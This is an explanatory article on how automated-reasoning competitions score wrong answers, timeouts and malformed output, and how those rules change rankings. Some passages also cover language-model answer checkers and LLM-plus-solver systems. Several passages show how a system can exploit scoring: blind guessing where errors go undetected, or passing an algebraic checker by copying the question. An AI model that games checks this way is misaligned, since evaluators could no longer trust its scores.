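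ICCMA's 2019 *Competition Format and Rules* gave one point for a correct answer, took away five for a wrong one, and gave zero for empty or unreadable output. An incomplete list of sets earned a fraction of a point. ICCMA's *Aggregated results by semantics* has these figures for the preferred track, where each solver received 1,304 instances.

| Solver | Correct | Wrong | No usable answer | Score |
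|---|---|---|---|---|
| mu-toksia | 1,304 | 0 | 0 | 1,304 |
| CoQuiAAS | 1,301 | 0 | 3 | 1,301 |
| ASPARTIX | 1,299 | 5 | 0 | 1,274 |
| pyglaf | 1,257 | 47 | 0 | 1,022 |
| EqArgSolver | 1,166 | 0 | 138 | 1,166 |
| Yonas | 1,009 | 1 | 294 | 837 |
| DREDD | 863 | 236 | 205 | −436 |

The rows are in order of correct answers, and ranking by score changes the order of only one pair. Pyglaf solved 91 more instances than EqArgSolver but lost 235 points for its 47 errors, so EqArgSolver came fourth and pyglaf fifth. The two would tie at a penalty of 91/47, or about 1.94, close to the 2 in the worked example. Both solvers are symbolic, so the reversal comes from how they fail rather than from their solver family.

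One task within the track isolates the effect. Both solvers got 293 of 326 instances right when deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred set, according to the error and timeout counts in *ICCMA 2019* (Bistarelli, Santini and colleagues, 2019). Pyglaf answered its other 33 wrongly and scores 128, while EqArgSolver timed out on its other 33 and scores 293.

In other ICCMA results, the actual penalty was at or near the one that would tie two solvers. In the 2019 track on stage sets, pyglaf had 1,300 right and two wrong, while CoQuiAAS had 1,289 right and none wrong. They would have tied at a penalty of 11/2 = 5.5, so pyglaf finished one point ahead under the actual penalty of five and would have finished one point behind under a penalty of six. On one task in 2017, TU Wien's results table shows that cegartix, with 273 right and nine wrong, tied with argmat-dvisat, with 228 right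 and none wrong, at 228 points under the five-point penalty.

A tying penalty based on only a few errors can also change a lot when a single answer changes. If pyglaf had got one of its correct answers on stage sets wrong, the tying penalty would have fallen from 5.5 to 10/3 (about 3.3), and CoQuiAAS would have beaten pyglaf. If one of pyglaf's two errors had been a timeout instead, the tying penalty would have risen to 11. Evaluators who report a tying penalty should therefore also report the error counts.

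By 2021, ICCMA had separate tracks for exact and approximate solvers. *Design and Results of ICCMA 2021* (Lagniez, Mailly and colleagues, 2021) explains that a single wrong answer about one kind of set excluded an exact solver from the ranking for that kind, which amounts to an unlimited penalty. In the new approximate track, a wrong answer scored zero, like a timeout, so it carried no penalty.

In the 2025 successor to the approximate track, solvers had 60 seconds per instance to decide whether an argument belongs to every preferred set. The learned solver FastAFGCN, a neural network, got 298 answers right, and the symbolic solver Scallop, which relies on a SAT solver, got 291. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, 2025) ranks them by correct answers alone and does not list the wrong ones, so the penalty per wrong answer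 at which they would tie cannot be calculated from the rankings. But there were 322 instances, so FastAFGCN made at most 24 errors. If it made all 24 and Scallop made none, they would tie at a penalty of 7/24, or about 0.3. If Scallop made none, eight errors by FastAFGCN would be enough for a one-point penalty to put Scallop ahead.

### Averaging over categories

Benchmarks usually group their tasks into categories, and an evaluator can either add up all the points or average the categories. SV-COMP averages. Sultan and colleagues give its formula as

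score = (N/k) × (s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂ + … + s_k/n_k),

where k is the number of categories, sᵢ is the score in category i, nᵢ is the number of tasks in it, and N is the total number of tasks. Every category has equal weight, so a task in a small category counts for more than a task in a large one.

This can change the ranking in the worked example. Suppose the 1,000 tasks consist of 800 program loops and 200 programs with pointers, with the following results.

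| | Loops (800 tasks) | Pointers (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, right / wrong / unanswered | 760 / 20 / 20 | 140 / 40 / 20 |
| Symbolic, right / wrong / unanswered | 600 / 0 / 200 | 180 / 0 / 20 |

The totals are the same as before, so the learned solver leads by 840 to 780 at λ = 1 when the evaluator adds up all the points. If the evaluator instead averages the scores for the two task types, each pointer task counts four times as much as each loop task. Both solvers then average 82.5% correct answers, (95% + 70%)/2 for the learned solver and (75% + 90%)/2 for the symbolic one. The penalty at which they tie drops from 2 to zero, so any penalty puts the symbolic solver ahead. At λ = 1 it wins by 825 to 712.5.

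The ICCMA tables contain a case where a ranking reverses without any penalty. On the complete, preferred, stable and grounded tracks together, pyglaf had 4,225 correct answers and EqArgSolver had 4,144. But when the share of correct answers is averaged over the four tracks, EqArgSolver leads with 91.9% to pyglaf's 87.9%. Pyglaf did badly on the grounded track, which had half as many instances as each of the others but counts equally in the average. Its poor result there came almost entirely from one task, on which ICCMA (2019) lists 34 right answers and 292 wrong ones.

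Changing which tasks are counted can reverse a ranking that holds at every penalty. In ICCMA's *Overall results* for 2019, ASPARTIX had 7,560 right answers and 210 wrong, and pyglaf had 7,478 right and 341 wrong, so ASPARTIX leads at every penalty. Without the grounded track, pyglaf leads at every penalty, with 7,118 right and 49 wrong, compared with 6,908 right and 210 wrong for ASPARTIX.

Adding up points across categories gives most weight to the kinds of task that organisers could collect in bulk. For example, Beyer and Strejček report that one SV-COMP category, based on an Intel software module, grew from 146 tasks to 836 between 2025 and 2026. In a plain sum, its maximum contribution would have grown almost sixfold. Averaging prevents this, but it makes the result depend on where the organisers draw the boundaries between categories, and a few errors in a small category can move a solver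 down the ranking.

Changing the weights can reorder solvers even when the scoring ignores wrong answers. *Competitive evaluation of automated reasoning tools*, by Narizzano, Pulina and Tacchella, applies seven scoring rules to the same runs from a 2005 contest for solvers of quantified Boolean formulas, an extension of satisfiability. The rules used only the number of problems solved and the time taken, and only two pairs of rules agreed on the full ranking. The solver QMRes came fifth by number of problems solved, but second under a rule from the SAT competition that divides a fixed number of points for each problem among the solvers that solve it, so a solver earns more for problems that few others can solve.

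## How do solver competitions score errors, timeouts and crashes?

In solver competitions, a solver that prints "unknown", runs out of time or crashes usually neither gains nor loses points on that task. Competitions differ more in how they treat wrong answers. Some deduct a fixed number of points for each one, while others rank solvers first by number of errors or drop a solver from the ranking after a single error. Other scores are based on running time and, without a separate penalty for errors, count a wrong answer as no worse than a timeout.

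### Fixed penalties at SMT-COMP and SV-COMP

SMT-COMP is the annual competition for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which answer "sat" if a formula about numbers, arrays and other data has a solution and "unsat" if it has none. At the first edition, in 2005, a correct answer earned one point and an "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing. SMT-COMP's *Judging and Scoring* gives the penalties as eight points for a wrong "unsat" and four for a wrong "sat". With a penalty of λ points, a solver gained on average by answering only if its confidence was above the break-even level of λ/(1 + λ), which was 88.9% for "unsat" and 80% for "sat".

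The organisers explained the difference by how hard each error is to avoid. To conclude "unsat", a solver has to derive a contradiction from the formula, so a wrong "unsat" means that a step in the derivation was invalid. A solver may answer "sat" because it found no contradiction, and that answer is wrong if it missed one. The organisers called this second failure incompleteness, and considered completeness harder to achieve than soundness. A wrong "unsat" is also likely to do more harm. Program verifiers typically use an SMT solver to check whether a bug can occur, so a wrong "unsat" hides a bug, while a wrong "sat" raises a false alarm.

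SV-COMP, the software verification competition, has raised its penalties for wrong answers since it began. Beyer (2013) reports in *Second Competition on Software Verification* that the organisers doubled them after the first year, to make it harder for correct results to compensate for incorrect ones. The 2013 rules deducted four points for a false alarm and eight for a wrong proof, so the 2012 penalties must have been two and four. A correct alarm earned one point and a correct proof two, so the ratio of penalty to reward rose from 2 to 4. The ratio is now 16. The 2026 scoring table deducts 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, and Beyer and Strejček write that it has been in use since 2021.

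Unlike SMT-COMP in 2005, SV-COMP doubles both the reward and the penalty for a proof, so both verdicts have the same threshold, and the doubling only changes how much a proof counts relative to a bug. Beyer says the value of a result depends on how difficult the task is and whether the answer is correct, and that the community agreed on points to reflect this.

The 2013 results show how much the size of the penalty mattered. ESBMC solved 2,094 of the 2,315 tasks, more than the 1,987 solved by the overall winner, a version of CPAchecker. But it made 38 errors, compared with the winner's four, and came third with 1,919 points to the winner's 2,090.

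With the same answers and the 2012 penalties, ESBMC would have won. Recalculated from the published category scores, its total would have been at least 2,170 points with every penalty halved, and neither of the two CPAchecker versions ahead of it could have reached 2,160. Errors in small categories hurt ESBMC's overall score most, because SV-COMP averages over categories. In the bit-vector category, with only 32 programs, ESBMC lost 28 points for three false alarms and two missed bugs, and each of those points counted as about seven in the overall score.

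UFO won four categories, and Beyer calls it the best tool by amount of successful verification, yet its overall score was −208. Its developers had opted out of four other categories, which covered bit vectors, concurrency, heap manipulation and memory safety. The published table left out UFO's results in those categories, but the organisers still ran the tool on them and counted the results in the overall score. UFO would have scored about 1,717 points from the six categories with published scores alone. It lost about 1,925 points on the other four, which contained only 128 programs. A rule that made UFO answer "unknown" on unsupported programs would have avoided that loss.

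SMT-COMP now protects solvers from this kind of loss. If a solver does not support some of the formulas in a division, the organisers record an immediate "unknown" for them without running the solver.

Since 2025, SV-COMP has awarded medals only to tools with positive scores, so a tool can no longer win one by having the least negative total. One of the competition's rankings counts only claims that a program violates its specification, and in 2026 the organisers added one that counts only claims that a program is correct. A tool that finds bugs well but sometimes wrongly reports that faulty programs are correct can do well in the older ranking and badly in the new one.

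Beyer and Strejček (2025), in *SV-COMP 2025*, say a ranking measure should be easy to understand, reproducible, and computable for one tool without knowing the other tools' results. They also announced plans to introduce new rules for AI-based tools in 2026, but the summary of changes in their 2026 report doesn't include any.

### A penalty with a floor

VNN-COMP is a competition for tools that verify neural networks. In a typical task, the tool must either find a small change to an image that makes a network misclassify it or prove that no such change exists. The 2025 competition gave ten points for a correct answer of either kind and deducted 150 for a wrong one (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Timeouts, runtime errors and "unknown" scored zero. The penalty ratio is therefore 15, and the break-even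 confidence, above which answering scores better on average than "unknown", is 93.75%.

That threshold applies to the raw points, which the organisers then rescale. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100, and the others get a proportional share. If a tool's points on a benchmark are negative, its score there is zero in the published tables. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks.

Because of the rescaling, an error lowers the final score more on a small benchmark than on a large one. CORA, a verifier from Munich, made two errors in the main track. One was on a benchmark of 1,080 tasks about classifying sentences, where it reduced CORA's score from 90.9 to 89.5. The other was on a benchmark of twelve tasks about safety certificates for controllers. CORA earned 110 points for getting the other eleven right, but the error brought its total down to −40, which counted as zero. This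 lowered its final score by 91.7 points.

The floor at zero also lowers the break-even confidence, most of all for weak tools. Suppose a tool has three correct answers on the twelve-task benchmark and could attempt a fourth task. A right answer gains ten points, and a wrong one loses only the 30 points the tool already has, because its score cannot fall below zero. Answering raises the expected score at any confidence above 30/40, or 75%. A tool with no correct answers cannot lower its score by guessing, while a tool with eleven has a threshold of 110/120, or 91.7%.

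SobolBox benefited most from the floor. It tests a network on sampled inputs and, if it finds no violation, can report that the property holds without proving it. On a benchmark of 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks, it got ten right and 33 wrong, for −4,850 points. The best tool had 1,000 points, so without the floor this result would have taken 485 off SobolBox's final score of 593, which was already the lowest. In the main track, SobolBox had 1,439 answers counted as correct and 55 as incorrect, while NNV had 1,101 correct and none incorrect. The two would tie on raw points if a wrong answer lost about 6 times as many points as a correct answer earned (338/55). VNN-COMP's ratio is 15, which puts NNV well ahead.

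NNV's result on an image benchmark shows what happens when a solver's accuracy is just below the break-even confidence of 93.75%. The organisers published two sets of results, which differ in whether a counterexample still counts if it misses by up to a millionth. Under the strict version, all 190 of NNV's answers counted as correct, and it got the top score of 100. Under the tolerant version, 19 of them counted as wrong, which reduced its accuracy to 90%, its points from 1,900 to −1,140 and its benchmark score to zero. Overall, NNV dropped from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum.

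The same change raised the score on that benchmark of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, from 67.9 to 100, although its answers and points were the same in both versions. The organisers scale scores to the best tool, and α,β-CROWN had become the best tool on that benchmark. VNN-COMP's scores therefore don't meet SV-COMP's principle that a score should be computable for one tool alone.

### Errors before everything else

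SMT-COMP no longer deducts points for errors in its division rankings. It ranks solvers first by fewest errors, then by most correct answers, and then by time, in both 2025 (Bobot, Déharbe and colleagues, *20th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2025)*) and 2026 (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*). A solver with 999 correct answers and one error therefore ranks below a solver with one correct answer and no errors. Unlike the 2005 penalties, the ranking treats a wrong "sat" and a wrong "unsat" the same.

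A timeout, a crash without a response and an "unknown" all count as zero errors and zero correct answers. If a solver answers before it crashes or runs out of time, the answer still counts, whether it is right or wrong.

The incremental track imitates a program that sends an SMT solver one query after another, so a single benchmark can contain many queries. A solver that times out partway through keeps credit for the queries it has already answered correctly, but a wrong answer to any query cancels all its credit for that benchmark and adds an error to its total.

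The organisers needed a different rule to compare solvers across divisions, since errors in one division are little evidence about the others. From 2014 to 2018 they added up each solver's scores from the divisions it entered. They dropped this ranking in 2019 because it favoured solvers that entered many divisions, and brought it back with minor changes in 2025. If a solver makes no errors and solves n of the N formulas in a division, it earns (n/N)². If it makes any error, it gets −2 instead. The organisers multiply the result by the logarithm of N, so that large divisions count for more without dominating the total.

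Winterer and colleagues explain that any error in a division "renders a solver untrustworthy for that division". The solver loses two points, which cancels the points it earned from two other divisions of the same size that it completed perfectly. They describe this penalty as a balance between the community's interest in reliable solvers and the risk of stifling innovation.

They also calculate when it pays to enter a solver that may have a bug. If b is the probability of at least one wrong answer in the division, a solver that can otherwise solve everything has an expected score of

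(1 − b) − 2b = 1 − 3b,

which is positive when b is below one third. A less capable solver can afford less risk. If it solves only half of the formulas, a clean run earns 0.25, and entering pays only when b is below 0.25/2.25, or about 11%.

The one-in-three risk covers the whole division. If a solver answers 300 formulas and its errors are independent, each answer must be at least 99.86% likely to be right for the chance of making no errors to exceed two thirds. This is much stricter than SV-COMP's 94.1%.

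In practice, errors often have a common cause, and the rule is more lenient towards such errors than fixed penalties are. A single bug can produce dozens of wrong answers in one division, and the solver still gets −2, whereas fixed penalties would count each wrong answer. The k-induction fault that caused ESBMC's burst of wrong "safe" verdicts would have ruined its score under SV-COMP's rules, but under SMT-COMP's it would have counted as one bad result in each division it affected. The drawback is that after a solver's first error in a division, further errors there don't lower its score in this ranking.

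### Exclusion after one wrong answer

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition tests solvers on problems made of weighted sums of yes-or-no variables, often with a quantity to minimize. The 2026 results page from CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, ranks solvers by the number of instances solved. Solvers are excluded from the ranking in any category where they give a wrong answer. ICCMA, the argumentation competition, adopted a similar rule for exact solvers in 2021.

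Excluding solvers that make errors is slightly harsher than ranking them by number of errors first. At SMT-COMP, a solver with one error ranks above a solver with two, and it can win if every rival has made more errors. In the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a solver with one error is not ranked. PRINTEMPS, an incomplete solver, settled none of the 208 instances in one category and came eleventh of eleven, but a solver that settled 207 and got the last one wrong would have been left out of the ranking.

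The rule can also decide who wins. In that category, UWrMaxSat-SCIP solved 179 instances and OR-Tools CP-SAT solved 175. If UWrMaxSat-SCIP had given one wrong answer, it would have lost first place to CP-SAT, however large its lead.

### Scoring by time

CRIL also publishes a PAR-2 (penalized average runtime) score for each solver. Each solved task counts as the time the solver took, and each unsolved task counts as twice the time limit. The solver with the lowest total or average wins.

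In a 60-instance category of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, the penalty for each unsolved instance works out to about 3,600 seconds. The solver scip-printemps solved 51 instances in a total of 1,883 seconds and left nine unsolved, which added about 32,400 seconds and brought its PAR-2 score to 34,281. The solver Exact solved all 60, so its score of 1,049 was its total running time.

Under PAR-2, a solver can make up for an unsolved task by being faster on the others, and the time limit determines how much faster it must be. Suppose solver A solves 101 tasks in a total of 1,000 seconds, and solver B solves 100 of them in a total of 100 seconds. With a limit of 1,200 seconds per task, PAR-2 adds twice the limit, or 2,400 seconds, for the task B missed. B's total is 2,500, so A wins. With a limit of 400 seconds, PAR-2 adds only 800. B's total is then 900, so B wins, even though both solvers'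 answers and running times are the same.

PAR-2 has no separate charge for a wrong answer. In the definition that Winterer and colleagues use, it costs twice the time limit, the same as a timeout. Let T be the time limit, and suppose a solver has an answer ready after t seconds that is right with probability p. Submitting it costs

pt + (1 − p) × 2T

on average, while leaving the task unsolved costs 2T. Submitting is cheaper for any p above zero, so the break-even confidence is 0%, as it is for accuracy.

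A program that guesses "sat" or "unsat" at random after one second would do well under this scoring. With a 20-minute limit, as at SMT-COMP, its score would average about 1,200 seconds per task. A solver that never gives a wrong answer but solves fewer than half of the tasks would always do worse.

Organisers therefore combine PAR-2 with another rule. CRIL excludes solvers with wrong answers and ranks the rest by the number of instances solved. SMT-COMP added PAR-2 in 2026 for solvers that extend another team's solver. Such a solver can win a division only if its PAR-2 score is at least 10% better than the original's, which prevents a team from winning with a trivial modification. SMT-COMP still ranks solvers within each division by errors first.

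### How confident each rule requires a solver to be

The following table lists the rules from the most tolerant of wrong answers to the least.

| Rule | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Non-answer | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-2 alone | Charged its running time | Charged 2T | Charged 2T | 0% |
| SV-COMP 2012 | +1 or +2 | −2 or −4 | 0 | 66.7% |
| SMT-COMP 2005, "sat" | +1 | −4 | 0 | 80% |
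| SV-COMP 2013 | +1 or +2 | −4 or −8 | 0 | 80% |
| ICCMA 2019 | +1 | −5 | 0 | 83.3% |
| SMT-COMP 2005, "unsat" | +1 | −8 | 0 | 88.9% |
| VNN-COMP 2025, before rescaling | +10 | −150 | 0 | 93.75% |
| SV-COMP 2026 | +1 or +2 | −16 or −32 | 0 | 94.1% |
| SMT-COMP 2026, division ranking | Counts after errors | Ranks below all solvers with fewer errors | No effect on errors | In effect 100% |
| Pseudo-Boolean Competition 2026 | Counts towards rank | Exclusion from the category | No credit | In effect 100% |

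Suppose a learned solver answers every task and is right 90% of the time. On 100 tasks where it reports a bug, SV-COMP's 2013 rules would have given it 90 − 40 = +50 points. The 2026 rules give it 90 − 160 = −70, which is less than a program that never answers would get. At VNN-COMP its total would also be negative before the floor is applied, and at SMT-COMP it would rank below every solver with fewer than ten errors.

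### The 2009 vote on scoring SAT solvers

Organisers have also disagreed about how much a timeout should matter. The SAT Competition (2009) asked submitters to vote on a scoring scheme. Each had one vote and could propose an alternative.

The organisers had heard two criticisms of the existing "purse" system, which divides each problem's points among the solvers that solve it. One was that it mixed two goals. Users want a robust solver that will probably solve their problems, while researchers also want to reward an innovative solver that succeeds where others fail. The other was that one solver's results could change how two others ranked against each other.

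The organisers rescored the 2007 results for the vote, and the results show how far the purse system could depart from a count of problems solved. On one set of 201 problems, MiniSat solved the most, 71, and had 24,601 purse points. TTS solved only 37 but had 36,457 points, the highest score in the table.

The organisers offered several replacements:

- Rank solvers by the number of problems solved, and use total time only to break ties. Speed can then never make up for an unsolved problem.
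- Add up the running times and charge a multiple of the time limit for each unsolved problem. PAR-2 is the version with a multiple of two.
- Add up the logarithms of the times instead, because the difference between 100 and 1,000 seconds matters more to people than the difference between 100 and 200.
- Add a further charge for every family of problems in which a solver solves nothing. Marijn Heule, a SAT researcher, proposed this to favour solvers that work on a wide range of problems.

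With logarithms, the choice of multiple could change the winner. A version of the solver SATzilla solved 69 of the same 201 problems, two fewer than MiniSat, but was faster. It scored better than MiniSat when the multiple was 10, 100 or 1,000, but worse at 10,000. With plain running times, MiniSat scored better at all four multiples.

The organisers asked whether a solver that is ten times faster should beat one that solves a single extra problem, and wrote that the answer probably depends on the user. None of their proposed formulas included a term for wrong answers, so the vote was only about how to weigh unsolved problems against speed.

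## What counts as an answer when the output is malformed or unchecked?

Before a competition can award points, a program has to classify each run as correct, wrong or no answer. It extracts a verdict from the solver's output, checks the format of any evidence the rules require, runs a checker on that evidence, and compares the verdict with the expected result. An output can fail at any of these steps, and competitions differ on whether a given failure counts as a wrong answer or a non-answer. In SV-COMP, where the penalty ratio is 16, counting a failure as a wrong answer instead of a non-answer lowers the score by at least 16 points.

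### Finding the answer

SMT-COMP reads a solver's error messages along with its normal output. Winterer and colleagues tell developers to write nothing to the error channel, because the competition could misinterpret that output as a wrong result, and to avoid accidentally printing "sat" or "unsat". If the rule is applied literally, a crash with a warning about an "unsatisfied dependency" could be scored as a wrong answer, and the solver would then rank below every competitor that made no errors.

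Language models write long replies, and their answers can take many equivalent forms. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) describes two answer-checking programs that differed by about 20 percentage points on the same outputs. Two sizes of Qwen3, an open model, produced the outputs by answering each of 500 mathematics problems eight times. The prompt asked for a last line starting with "Answer:", but Qwen3 had learned in training to put the final answer in a typeset box, and it often left out the line. Three checkers gave these accuracies.

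| Checker | Where it looks for the answer | How it compares | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Answer:" line | As text, after some tidying | 18.6% | 35.1% |
| B | "Answer:" line, then box | As text, after some tidying | 78.2% | 71.7% |
| C | Its own search, including the box | By algebra | 96.4% | 94.5% |

The original disagreement was between B and C, which differ by 18.2 points on the smaller model and 22.8 on the larger. The post attributes this gap to B rejecting equivalent answers, such as 0.5 when the answer key has ½, or 2√2 when it has √8. Extraction accounts for the difference between A and B, which is 59.6 points on the smaller model and 36.7 on the larger.

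C also has its own extraction code, so comparing B and C doesn't isolate equivalence perfectly. Results on the AIME contest still support the attribution. All AIME answers are whole numbers, so equivalence hardly matters there, and B and C differ by only 1 to 3 points, while A remains more than 60 points below B.

Under a penalty, a checker that finds no answer can record a non-answer, but one that finds a right answer and fails to recognise it records an error, so the solver loses the point and a further λ. If every uncredited reply counts as wrong and λ is 16, Qwen3-8B scores −271 per 100 replies with checker B and +38 with checker C. But checking by algebra accepts x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)², so a model asked to factorise x² − 2x + 1 could pass by copying the question.

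Whether training appears to help can depend on the checker. After training to shorten its reasoning, Qwen3-8B rose from 78.2% to 85.7% under B but fell from 96.4% to 93.0% under C. The trained model wrote plainer text, which B handles better, but it often left out the box, and C cannot parse a bare word such as "north" after "Answer:". A second pass that parses those lines recovers 3.2 points for the trained 8B model and 5.5 for the trained 14B model, bringing both to about 96%. That is roughly level with the untrained 8B model and slightly above the untrained 14B model.

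### Malformed evidence

SV-COMP requires a witness for every alarm in its regular categories, and for proofs in categories where the validators are mature enough. A script checks that the witness has a supported format, a type that matches the verdict, and valid syntax. (The organisers skip the syntax check for Java because no tool for it exists.) Beyer and Strejček explain that a task counts as unsolved if a required witness fails any of these checks. As written, this rule also exempts wrong verdicts from penalties, so a false alarm that would lose 16 points with a well-formed witness loses none with a broken one.

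In one SMT-COMP track, every formula is a list of statements that contradict each other, and the solver has to find a smaller set that is still contradictory, called an unsatisfiable core. The solver earns one point for each statement it leaves out, so a core of 12 statements from a list of 100 earns 88. A malformed core earns zero but doesn't count as an error. If the solver prints "unsat" and no core, the organisers treat the whole list as its core, which also earns zero. A core that is satisfiable counts as an error.

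In another SMT-COMP track, every formula has a solution, and the solver must print one, called a model, that defines every symbol the formula declares. The 2025 rules are inconsistent about partial models, which leave out a symbol. One passage calls an ill-formed model erroneous. A few lines later, the validating program is supposed to return UNKNOWN for malformed models, such as partial ones, and the scoring section counts UNKNOWN as zero errors. The 2026 rules keep both passages. The scoring formula uses the validator's output, so a partial model probably scores zero in practice, but under the other reading it would count as an error and severely lower the solver's ranking.

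| What goes wrong | SV-COMP 2026 | SMT-COMP 2026, cores | SMT-COMP 2026, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Malformed evidence | Zero, if a witness is required | Zero | Zero or error, depending on the passage |
| Right verdict, but the evidence is false | Zero, if a witness is required | Error | Error |
| Wrong verdict, well-formed evidence | Penalty | Error | Error |

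SMT-COMP is stricter about false evidence because the verdict is uninformative in these tracks. Every formula in the model track is satisfiable, so the model is treated as the real answer, since a program could print "sat" each time and be right.

### Correct verdicts that nobody confirms

Once an SV-COMP witness passes the format checks, validators try to confirm it, and one confirmation is enough. If no validator confirms a required witness, a correct verdict is labeled "correct-unconfirmed" and earns no points.

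Validation decided first place in the 2026 category on whether programs can reach an error. ESBMC-kind returned 9,729 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, while CPAchecker returned 8,418 and two false alarms. But validators failed to confirm 2,456 of ESBMC-kind's correct verdicts, a quarter of the total, compared with 365 of CPAchecker's. CPAchecker won by 12,866 points to 11,037.

An unconfirmed witness may still be correct. Validators have 90 seconds of processor time for an alarm and five minutes for a proof, while a verifier has fifteen minutes to find either. A validator that times out can turn a verifier's correct answer into a non-answer. Validators had fifteen minutes for proofs until 2026, when the organisers cut the limit to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem is to solve. Validators also make mistakes. CPAchecker's validator wrongly refuted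 131 alarms in the newer witness formats, though a verifier loses nothing from a wrong refutation if another validator confirms the witness.

### How checking changes the penalty

A satisfying assignment is easy to check by substituting its values into the formula and seeing whether every part comes out true. A claim that no satisfying assignment exists covers every combination of values, about 10³⁰ for 100 yes-or-no variables. Checking that claim requires a proof, which may be very long.

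If a solver checks its answers and withholds those that fail, its wrong answers become non-answers. With a perfect checker, an attempt that has probability p of being right scores p points on average, instead of p − λ(1 − p). At λ = 16, a language model that finds a satisfying assignment 20% of the time would average −12.6 points per attempt if it submitted everything, and +0.2 if it submitted only the answers that passed the check. It could also try again after a failure, and at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time.

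Some competitions leave this filtering to the solver. SV-COMP penalises a false alarm even if every validator rejected its witness, and VNN-COMP's results table counts missing counterexamples together with incorrect results. If a solver runs the check before it answers, as it has to in these competitions, the penalty matters mainly for verdicts that nobody can check, such as "unsat", "always halts" or "this property holds".

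In SV-COMP's 2026 medal tables, the medallists in the six main C categories and Java gave 42 wrong proofs, all in memory safety, concurrency and Java, where a proof needs no witness. The lack of witnesses may not be the cause, because these programs may also be harder to analyse. Termination proofs need no witness either, and the medallists in that category gave no wrong ones.

A penalty also has no effect unless someone notices the error. According to CRIL's *PB'25 competition*, the organisers of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition use a program to verify every satisfying assignment. They check a claim that no solution exists only by looking for a solution from another solver, and a claim to have found the best solution only by looking for a better one. CRIL calls both kinds of claim "not reliable", because a wrong one goes undetected if no other solver contradicts it.

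Suppose a wrong answer comes to light with probability r, and otherwise earns a point like a right one. The expected score of answering is then

1 − (1 + λ)r(1 − p),

which is positive when p > 1 − 1/((1 + λ)r). At λ = 16 the break-even confidence is 94.1% if every error comes to light, 88.2% if half do, and 41.2% if a tenth do. If fewer than one error in 17 comes to light, even a blind guess pays. Unsolved problems are the most tempting place to guess, since other solvers are least likely to find a solution there.

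VNN-COMP has benchmarks that can expose such guesses. In SoundnessBench, every task has a counterexample, and some are hidden where standard searches are unlikely to find them. A tool that reports "holds" on any of these tasks almost certainly has a bug. But Kaulen and colleagues only plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in future competitions, and want to require proofs for "holds" verdicts in the longer term.

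### When a translation fails

In some systems, a language model translates a question from English into logic, and a symbolic solver derives the answer. If the translation contains a syntax error, the solver cannot run, and the designers must decide what the system does next.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) falls back on the language model's own step-by-step answer when a translation fails to run. On AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, only 32.6% of GPT-4's translations ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer, so the solver got 19.6% of all questions right. The reported accuracy was 43.0%, so more than half of the correct answers came from the fallback. The fallback was right about 35% of the time, the same as GPT-4 without a solver.

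The published rates are enough to calculate what would have happened if a failed translation had counted as a non-answer.

| GPT-4 in Logic-LM | AR-LSAT | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| Without fallback: right / wrong / no answer | 19.6% / 13.0% / 67.4% | 64.2% / 15.7% / 20.1% |
| With fallback: right / wrong | 43.0% / 57.0% | 78.9% / 21.1% |
| Penalty ratio at which the two tie | 0.5 | 2.7 |

FOLIO is a set of expert-written questions about whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The fallback answered 73% of the failed translations correctly on FOLIO, so it still raises the score when each error is penalized two points. On AR-LSAT, it stops raising the score at a penalty of about half a point. Pan and colleagues reported accuracy, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the fallback could only help.

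Sending the solver's error message back to GPT-4 for a correction raised the share of translations that ran from 32.6% to 39.8% on AR-LSAT, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. If the corrections left the other translations unchanged, only about 53% of the repaired ones gave the right answer. An error message can help fix a misplaced symbol, but it doesn't show that a formula has the wrong meaning. In one example, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above", so the solver reasoned correctly from a false premise.

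*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) handled failures by translating each question ten times, discarding any translation that the prover Prover9 could not read, and taking a majority vote among the rest. Syntax errors affected 13% of GPT-4's translations, but only 2% of its final predictions on FOLIO were errors, meaning that all ten translations had failed. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about once in a billion questions, so they must have clustered on particular questions.

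A translation can also run but lose information. In one example, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. The translation omits the fact that Harry is a person, so the prover cannot conclude that he gained knowledge and returns "uncertain". In FOLIO, "uncertain" is a definite answer, correct when the original premises leave the question open, so this omission produces a wrong answer. LINC returned "uncertain" on 57% of questions, compared with 41% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4.

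LINC and GPT-4 alone had similar accuracy on FOLIO, at 72.5% and 75.3%. If a user treats every "uncertain" as a non-answer, LINC gives about 38 right answers and 3 wrong ones per 100 questions, while GPT-4 gives about 48 right and 11 wrong. With one point for each right answer, the two tie when each wrong answer loses about 1.2 points, and LINC leads when the penalty is higher.

Failed translations remain a problem for smaller models, according to *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026), which trains such models on examples from larger ones. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* describes a system in which five language-model classifiers vote. The system consults the solver Z3 only when they split three to two, and if Z3 has no verdict, the majority decides. The output is "valid" or "invalid" either way, so a reader who sees only the answer can't tell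 whether it came from Z3 or a narrow majority.

### When the right answer is in doubt

The last step compares the verdict with an expected result, which may be wrong. Olausson and colleagues found errors in 22 of the 204 FOLIO questions they planned to use and removed those questions. LINC and GPT-4 on its own then both failed on 21 of the remaining questions, and 16 of those turned out to be ambiguous or faulty too. When two methods that usually fail on different questions both disagree with the answer key, the key is worth rechecking.

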